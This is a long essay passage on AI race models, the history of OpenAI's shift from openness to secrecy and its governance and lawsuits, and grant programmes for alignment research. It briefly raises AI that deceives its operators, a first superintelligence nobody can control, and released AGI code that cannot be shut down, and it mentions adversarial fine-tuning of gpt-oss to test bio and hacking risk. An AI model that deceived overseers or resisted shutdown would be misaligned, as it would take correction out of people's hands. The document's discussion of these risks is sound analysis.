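The version of the model with public capabilities bears most directly on sharing. The second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the gap in their capabilities. This isn't worth doing if the leader's safety level is no higher than that gap divided by enmity. When enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If publishing its code cuts its lead to 0.2, its safety level also falls to 0.2. If publishing also halves enmity, the safety level stays at 0.4. In this model, sharing makes the outcome safer only when it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing discoveries and merging projects as ways to build trust.

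Teams in the model choose once, cannot negotiate, and all dislike one another equally. Precautions slow a team down, and outsiders cannot reduce that delay by finding a better method or pointing out a mistake. The model also has no step in which a team publishes anything, so it gives no estimate of how far sharing would narrow a lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that can promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Such a promise could reduce enmity without helping a rival catch up.

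### How suddenly AI improves

Days after OpenAI's announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked its plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. But the bomb destroys half the planet if its maker gets a detail wrong, so preventing the monopoly causes a catastrophe.

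Asked about a villain called "Dr. Evil", OpenAI's founders had said that many well-meaning people with AI would stop him. Alexander thought this missed the main danger, that nobody would be able to control the first superintelligence. He described a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Good can win only by attracting better researchers and getting well ahead. If he publishes his designs before he finishes testing, Dr. Amoral can run them the same day. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, adds that OpenAI's published results could create more competitors who care less about safety than the established laboratories.

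Alexander accepted that sharing makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because many people would then have systems of similar strength. He feared a sudden, or "hard", takeoff, perhaps from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond a human's in a month. His evidence was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. He suspected that the later gains in intelligence needed little new design and that engineers might achieve them by adding more simulated neurons. Testing an AI at the level of a cow would also show little about how it would behave once it was much more intelligent than its testers.

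Alexander was less persuasive about monopoly. He argued that governments break up companies that become too powerful, and that Microsoft had lost its dominance to competitors. But a government may not have time to act if a takeoff is sudden. Alexander admitted that a fast takeoff in which the AI remained obedient would make Dr. Evil a real concern, but he saw this as another reason not to give Dr. Evil the research.

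Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that a sudden takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions could afford, and to use it fairly efficiently already, so it could not multiply its resources overnight. He repeated his 2008 point that a mind needs time to learn from the world. He also argued from biology that simply adding neurons might be harder than Alexander supposed. In mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of ten thousand, a signal crosses the network through about the same number of connections, because each neuron in a larger brain has more connections.

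These arguments also shaped his answer about Dr. Amoral. A secret project that needed enormous computers and constant contact with the world would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop it if the public demanded openness. Unlike Alexander, he expected slow progress to leave a few very large AIs in charge, because a more intelligent system earns more money, which its owner can spend on more intelligence. Secrecy would let the owners use ordinary conversation to steer what people buy and how they vote. He compared this with Volkswagen, whose secret software had made its cars appear cleaner than they were. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was really good.

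Hibbard was right that the first systems would be expensive, but that weakens part of his case for open source. If only a few institutions can run the code, publishing it gives ordinary people little power of their own, although independent experts can still read it. Publication most helps the few rivals with enough computers to run the code, and these are the competitors Bostrom worried about.

The speed of a takeoff remains uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that AI systems which write much of the code for AI research may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. They also cite sceptics who expect procurement and production to hold back even brilliant ideas. The speed matters more to the case for sharing than almost any other forecast. Outsiders have time to find flaws in a published method if rivals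 need years to turn it into a dangerous system, but if rivals need only a few weeks, whoever is least careful will probably act before the reviewers have finished.

### Later models and experiments

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is no worse for a team than the victory of a rival it hates. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed a disaster to be much worse. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. The results depend on how many times greater the harm of a catastrophe is than the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

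If two equally capable states are fairly sure how the race would go and the loser would get nothing, then according to the formulas, both race when they rate the harm of a catastrophe below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the result depends on trust. If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause attractive without anyone publishing code.

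The 15 per cent risk is a rough estimate from surveys of researchers, and the model treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once. Two of the paper's seven authors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by other researchers, reaches the gloomier result that a catastrophe that harms everybody does not affect a state's decision to race. This is plausible if the state expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway, but much less so if its own restraint makes disaster less likely, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so even a selfish state may do better to hold back.

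More recent models also cast doubt on the idea that ignorance is safest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are equal on safety cannot sustain a permanent agreement to slow down, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk are willing to stop if their rivals do. When they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding on in the hope that the other will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

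The difference arises because teams in the 2013 model move only once, so they can use information about rivals to decide how much risk to take but not to maintain an agreement. Disclosing capabilities is therefore more useful when developers have agreed to slow down than when they have not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September 2026. A slowdown would be difficult to verify because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, inspectors cannot count AI capabilities as they can planes or missiles.

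Domingos and Han tested a simpler race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round, two players secretly chose between a safe move, which took them forward one step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each. The player in front won 100 points but risked losing everything. That risk depended on how often the player had chosen the unsafe move, up to a maximum the researchers set in advance.

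*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no clear difference to how often people played safe. People's unsafe moves were more closely linked to their own first move, their rival's last move, and whether they were ahead or behind. If falling behind makes people reckless, a leader that shares its work might make its followers less reckless as well as help them catch up. The evidence for this is weak, because the links came from exploratory analysis and the setback in the game harmed only the winner. Seven language models also played the game, and they differed widely from one another. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their choices are a poor guide to what real developers would do.

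Secrecy may also protect a lead less well than the models assume. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which people played companies and governments, and reports that theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in all the games. Role-playing cannot show how often real spies succeed, but a leader that relies on secrecy could easily overestimate how much time it has for safety work.

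### What a leader can publish

A project can avoid some of these dangers by choosing what to share. Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately:

| Kind of openness | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, dangerous near the end of a race | Useful applications spread faster, but rivals catch up |
| Data | Much like science and code | Some data sets also contain private information |
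| Safety methods and risks | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can find mistakes and contribute |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely attractive goals gain trust |

In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) took this general case for selective sharing further. She separated strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, from technical information, and within the technical part she separated papers and data from complete code. Papers and data are more useful to other researchers and less dangerous, because turning a paper into a working system takes considerable skill. She thought releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might be impossible to shut down.

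Krakovna suggested publishing the objective function, the part of the program that defines what the AI tries to achieve, while withholding the part that makes it effective. The public could then judge the system's purpose without being able to build it. This would work best for an AI whose designers write down its goals. A system that learns from examples may pick up goals that are not in its objective function, so outsiders would need to test its behaviour too. Krakovna also admitted that it is hard to verify what a company has really shared, and proposed that the leading developers agree on joint guidelines.

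Safety work can reveal more than its authors intend. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that publishing test results before a product's release could alert competitors to coming improvements and make them rush. The questions in a test for dangerous abilities could also help someone train a model to have those abilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes a similar problem for governments. Researchers who estimate how much damage an AI could do to a country's computer networks may need detailed knowledge of those networks, which the country would be reluctant to give a rival. Tiered access reduces both problems, because inspectors can examine sensitive results in confidence. Bostrom suggested a trusted neutral body that would monitor several projects and help them coordinate at critical moments. He also suggested that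 developers own shares in one another, so each would profit from a rival's success.

A leading project must also decide when to share its work. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever the project publishes today will probably have spread anyway by the time the race becomes dangerous. Bostrom therefore considered a policy of starting open and closing later, which would bring the early benefits of sharing with little long-term drawback. However, people who support openness because they fear a monopoly can't rely on a promise that the leader may withdraw when it starts to matter. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever nevertheless recommended much the same policy in a 2016 email, quoted by Willison (2024), while the laboratory was still publicly promising to share its work.

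## OpenAI: a donor-funded laboratory that became a leader

OpenAI did roughly what Sutskever recommended. It began in 2015 as a donor-funded nonprofit that published most of its work. Within eight years, it was selling the strongest language model available and refusing to describe how it had built the model.

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the laboratory to Elon Musk in an email of 25 May 2015. He thought humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The original, which built the atomic bomb, was a government programme, but Altman wanted a private one, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. In June, six months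 before the launch, he added that the founders would keep discussing which work to release as open source, which left room for secrecy.

### Founding promises and founding money

The public announcement of 11 December sounded more generous. In it, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Higginbotham (2015) wrote in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that any advances would be publicly available, which was more than the founders had promised.

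The founders also qualified their promises. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement that day, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". In the copy now on OpenAI's website, that phrase ends "as possible". In the incorporation papers, the founders wrote that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", but did not say who would decide when that was.

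Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The announced backers included Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, who had earlier supported the Singularity Institute, and Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to OpenAI's (2024) account of its dealings with Musk, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The total was about $135 million, or 13 to 14 per cent of the announced $1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $135 million on computing roughly every thirty hours.

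### Sutskever's email

Scott Alexander's essay attacking the plan reached the founders within weeks. A correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Musk a link and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever replied to Musk, Altman and Brockman on 2 January 2016 and largely conceded Alexander's point.

His argument assumes that there will be a hard takeoff and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both are true, a laboratory that publishes everything helps someone like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, provided he has enough hardware. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup."

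The longer text that Willison quotes includes a remark that OpenAI left out of the body of its 2024 account. Sutskever thought that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Good researchers like to publish, as Bostrom had noted, and a new laboratory competing with Google for staff had little else to offer them. But the remark is awkward for OpenAI because recruits who joined for the openness did not know that the founders expected to withdraw it, and the public did not see the email for eight years.

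Sutskever's safety argument for sharing less was respectable, and he held it from the start, so when OpenAI later withheld results, safety was not simply an excuse invented to protect revenue. But he gave no test for when OpenAI would be close enough to AGI to stop sharing, and he named nobody outside the company who would have a say.

### The computing bill

The founders expected their main difficulty to be a lack of ideas rather than a lack of computing power. In an early email that OpenAI later released, they told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that powerful ideas came from top people. They wrote that large computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role".

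By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. He told Musk that computers could run either many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly, and that nearly all progress came from the big experiments. Until recently nobody could spread a single experiment over many machines, so a university group could keep up with Google. Now engineers could combine hundreds of processors, and he estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown ten to a hundred times larger.

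A later analysis by OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is more than elevenfold growth in a year, so at constant chip prices, a budget that covered the largest run one year would cover less than a tenth of the largest run the next. Cheaper chips help, but not nearly enough for a charity to keep up if its donors give similar amounts each year.

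The founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year and discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman, objecting that this gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He also questioned Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* quotes the email from the court exhibits.

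Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The laboratory's dependence on Musk as a large donor gave him power over it. According to OpenAI, he did withhold funding during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

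Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and left in February 2018 after the others refused. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, adding, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. The Charter said OpenAI was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. OpenAI was planning to share selectively, and safety and security were the only reasons it gave. The Charter also tried to end the race to AGI by agreement, committing OpenAI to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead.

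In the same document, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affected society. This was probably the founders' most expensive commitment, because it required the laboratory to keep up with the richest companies in the world, whatever the cost.

The first important test of the new policy was GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce abuse and spam in bulk. OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages, and research partners, including groups at Cornell University and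 the Middlebury Institute, studied them before release. The Cornell researchers asked people to rate how credible the model's articles were.

| Released | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last version of GPT-2 to be released was nearly twice the size of the one before, but its text was only slightly more credible. The Middlebury group found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that identified text from the largest version about 95 per cent of the time. If one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495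 written by people. OpenAI accepted that the detector was not accurate enough to use on its own.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after nearly nine months, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This result doesn't show whether the caution worked or the model was never very dangerous. The delay was also less complete than it looked, because two students at Brown University had already reproduced the largest version in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Secrecy allowed a few months to study the model. That time may have been worth having, but it depended on how expensive the model was to copy, and GPT-2 was cheap to copy.

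### Investors, GPT-3 and GPT-4

In March 2019, between the first and second stages of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI created a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could receive up to a hundred times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it created the company because it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and wanted to offer employees a financial stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times what donors had given.

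OpenAI said that selling products would change its focus and that it would instead license some of its technology, mainly through Microsoft. Licensing gave it a financial reason not to publish its models, because few customers will pay much for access to a model they can download for free.

In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper, including its size of 175 billion parameters, but kept the weights private and sold access over the internet. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, most users lacked the machines to run so large a model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI therefore had both a financial and a safety reason to keep the weights private.

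When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. The technical report included extensive test results and described many risks, but it omitted the model's size, architecture, training data, hardware, amount of computing and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point and that safety would become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much, because AI would become so powerful that open-sourcing it made no sense.

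The Charter had mentioned only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. Five years later, OpenAI's chief scientist gave a main reason that the Charter had not mentioned.

### What the nonprofit still controls

The nonprofit's board kept the legal power to dismiss the company's managers, and in November 2023 it removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees, many of whom would soon have a chance to sell valuable shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The board could not sustain its decision against opposition from staff and investors. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

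In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it. Former employees and other critics appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the business became a public benefit corporation that October.

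The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the company's shares, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

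The foundation's position is formally strong, and it is far richer than any earlier AI charity. However, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company when the arrangement began, so the foundation was mostly supervising itself. It also gave up the profit cap. Under the cap, if the company had earned almost unlimited wealth from AGI, nearly all further profit would eventually have gone to the nonprofit. Ordinary shareholders now keep their proportion however large the profits become. None of the foundation's powers obliges the company to publish its research.

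### What donors were promised

Musk first sued in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). He withdrew that case and brought another in federal court in August. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026).

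According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Musk claimed at the trial that Altman and Brockman had obtained his donations by promising to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, then broken the promise for their own gain. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports the accusation that they "stole a charity". Musk's lawyers could point to Altman's email of September 2017 and to private notes from that November, in which Brockman worried that a commitment to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if the founders changed its form three months later. OpenAI replied that the lawyers had quoted the notes out of context.

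OpenAI said that Musk had agreed on the need for a for-profit company, quit when he could not control it, and never provided the $1 billion he had promised. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Altman also accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company.

On the promise of openness, OpenAI has a stronger case than Musk, who read Sutskever's plan to share less and approved it with a "Yup." But his approval could not commit the donors who gave the other $90 million and had only the public statements to rely on. On the promise to remain a nonprofit, Musk's case is stronger for the months after Altman's reassurance, though his own attempts to own most of a for-profit OpenAI weaken it.

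The court did not settle either question. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that, under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust once they decided that the deadline had passed. The jury was advisory, and the judge adopted its findings. In a post quoted by Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". That fairly describes what the jury decided, but it does not show that he would have won if he had sued in time.

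Musk promised to appeal, but the judge had reserved his antitrust claims for a second phase, and a party normally cannot appeal until the case ends. He asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. In late summer, Mondaq reported that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. MLex (2026) reported in July that the judge had appointed a mediator for the antitrust claims and everything else that had no final judgment. She had already expressed doubts about the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI.

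A separate suit by Musk's companies, over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones, is due to go to a jury in Texas on 15 March 2027. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published on 26 November, gives that date. It also describes the California case as closed, which seems premature unless the remaining claims ended in the autumn. Neither set of antitrust claims is likely to establish what OpenAI owed its donors.

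### What OpenAI shares now

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone may use, modify and sell them. The larger one runs on a single high-end processor and performed about as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, one of the smaller models OpenAI was then selling. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This test was a better safeguard than the staged release of GPT-2, because nobody can recall weights once they are published and the researchers had tried to do what an attacker would do.

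These models are not fully open, because OpenAI did not release the training data or the training code. With most major models, the company also publishes a safety report, called a system card, that describes its tests for dangerous abilities and the protections it has added. OpenAI chooses the tests and decides which releases need a report. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, which gave readers some evidence that did not come from the model's own developer.

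OpenAI's most striking recent act of sharing was in mathematics. It began training an internal model on 28 August 2026 and announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had resolved more than a hundred long-standing open problems and the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On 6 October, it published a much larger collection of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that the collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families, from about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

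The manuscripts carry an open-source licence, and many come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. People began checking the manuscripts immediately. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version at that point.

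OpenAI did not release the model, though it said it was working towards doing so responsibly. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that it did not publish the prompts or the model's name. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI formed the advisory group. The group had asked for disclosure of the model, prompts and computing, and had asked laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models, warning of "a two-tier system" in which laboratories get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI met the request about computing but only some of the others.

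Mathematicians have gained a great deal from the release, and they do not have to trust the company, because a correct proof is convincing no matter who wrote it. Very little else about an AI system can be verified this way. Outsiders cannot tell from a hundred correct proofs whether the model that wrote them would deceive its operators, and they cannot investigate that without access to the model. Sharing the manuscripts did little to reduce OpenAI's lead, whereas sharing the method that produced them might have reduced it a great deal.

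### A stake for the government

OpenAI was founded without government involvement, but it has since sought several kinds of government support. In 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and in October of that year it asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The contract was payment for services and the tax credit would have lowered OpenAI's building costs, but neither would have given the public a claim on its research.

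*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in July 2026, described a suggestion by Altman that OpenAI give the US government 5 per cent of its shares and that other leading AI developers do the same. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. The report relied on people familiar with the talks, who called them early and "conceptual" and said that a deal might need an act of Congress. OpenAI declined to comment, and it was unclear whether any other company would agree. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Altman first pitched a government stake in early 2025.

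At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the holding would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. The government would have received shares without paying for research, so this would not have been public funding. It is closer to Sutskever's definition of "Open", in which people share the proceeds but not the science, although people in other countries would get nothing. Like a windfall clause, such a gift could reduce hostility without spreading the technology. It would also give the government a financial interest in a company that it has to regulate. American officials had recently held up the release of OpenAI's newest models, according to the same report.

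### Too little money or too little control

One explanation for OpenAI's history is that donations could not pay for the computing, and the figures support it. Donors gave about $135 million, while the founders thought they needed billions a year. Musk said the same in 2018, though he later had good reason to deny it. A better board would not have closed that gap. A nonprofit determined to stay at the frontier needed money from either investors or a government, and investors were available.

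But the shortage of money explains the change in legal form better than it explains the secrecy. Sutskever recommended sharing less more than a year before the founders calculated how much their computing would cost, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 a month before it created the capped-profit company. Cost mattered only because the founders had decided they must compete with the leading laboratories. They could have studied safety on smaller models and published everything, as many university groups do. They would have had less influence, though perhaps also fewer imitators.

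The other explanation is that the governance failed. The founding promises contained phrases such as "when applicable", and the managers decided what those phrases meant. Donors had no agreed way to object, and the only one who sued did so too late. When the board dismissed the chief executive, the people with money at stake reversed the decision in less than a week. The strongest check came in 2025 from two state attorneys general, who sought to protect the charity's control and assets rather than its openness.

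This weakness appeared without the kind of ultraintelligent machine I. J. Good described. By August 2025 OpenAI was giving away models far more capable than GPT-3, so danger can hardly have been its reason for still keeping GPT-3's weights private. The five-year-old model had little commercial value left, and publishing its weights would have cost almost nothing. A board that took the founding promise seriously could have required the company to release each model's weights and methods once stronger models were freely available, unless it could give a specific reason not to. OpenAI would have kept its lead and its investors under that rule, but nobody with the power to impose it did so.

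## Grants to many teams: the 2015 safety programme and British public funds

OpenAI's donors funded one laboratory and had no say when its managers stopped publishing. A funder can avoid that risk by paying many separate teams, most of them at universities, where researchers build their careers on published work. If one team becomes secretive, the others keep publishing. Musk paid for a programme of this kind in 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI.

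### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading researchers signed it, and Musk promised $10 million to fund the research. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also supported MIRI, added $1,186,000. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 teams were chosen to share about $7 million over up to three years.

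A review panel judged the proposals in two rounds. The awards included $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom at Oxford and $69,000 for a conference on the future of work. Many of the research projects had much smaller budgets than the centre, averaging about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

The winners disagreed about how to make AI safe. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein planned to look for formal foundations for well-behaved AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the Swiss laboratory IDSIA dismissed mathematical proofs about self-improving machines because they needed unrealistic assumptions, and proposed instead to put a growing machine under pressure and see whether it kept to its constraints. A single laboratory would probably have picked one of these approaches. The institute also held back $4 million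 for whichever areas turned out to be most promising, much as Arrow had advised.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) candidly assesses the results, although the foundation was judging its own grant after only a year and a half. By then the programme had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and its researchers had organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy considered four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and thought nine others were promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. It was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, and suspected that some of them would have gone ahead anyway. It said the same of eight grants to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. It had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence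 in these judgments.

About eight of the 37 projects were below the bar for funding until Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a respectable result for the weakest of the funded proposals, though the institute might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants.

The review also shows how much a competition that funds many teams depends on the few people who choose them. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and sat on the panel. He argued for eleven proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and Open Philanthropy believed that they would have failed without him. Four of the ten won grants, so one reviewer may have made the difference for about a tenth of the awards.

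The programme left Open Philanthropy more worried that academics would relabel their existing research as safety work without changing it. A funder that pays for research before seeing results cannot easily prevent this, especially in a young field where few reviewers can tell the difference. The institute also paid its multi-year grants one year at a time, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire.

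The programme's largest effect may have been on public funding. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pressed the US National Science Foundation to use similar language in a call for proposals. An official there had contacted him partly because of the open letter. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the grants themselves played a part.

### The Alignment Project

Ten years later the British government ran a larger competition. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Alignment here means getting AI systems to do what people intend, which Bostrom called the control problem. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, from a mixture of backers:

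| Kind of funder | Members |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropic and venture funders | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures |

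The largest company gift on record is OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon for experiments that a university could not normally afford.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average was about £450,000. An institute researcher helped each shortlisted team improve its plan but did not sit on the panel that made the final assessment.

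Recipients include LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit, and a group around the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. The economists plan to examine how designers might control an AI by choosing what it remembers and forgets, work that few AI companies would think of hiring them to do.

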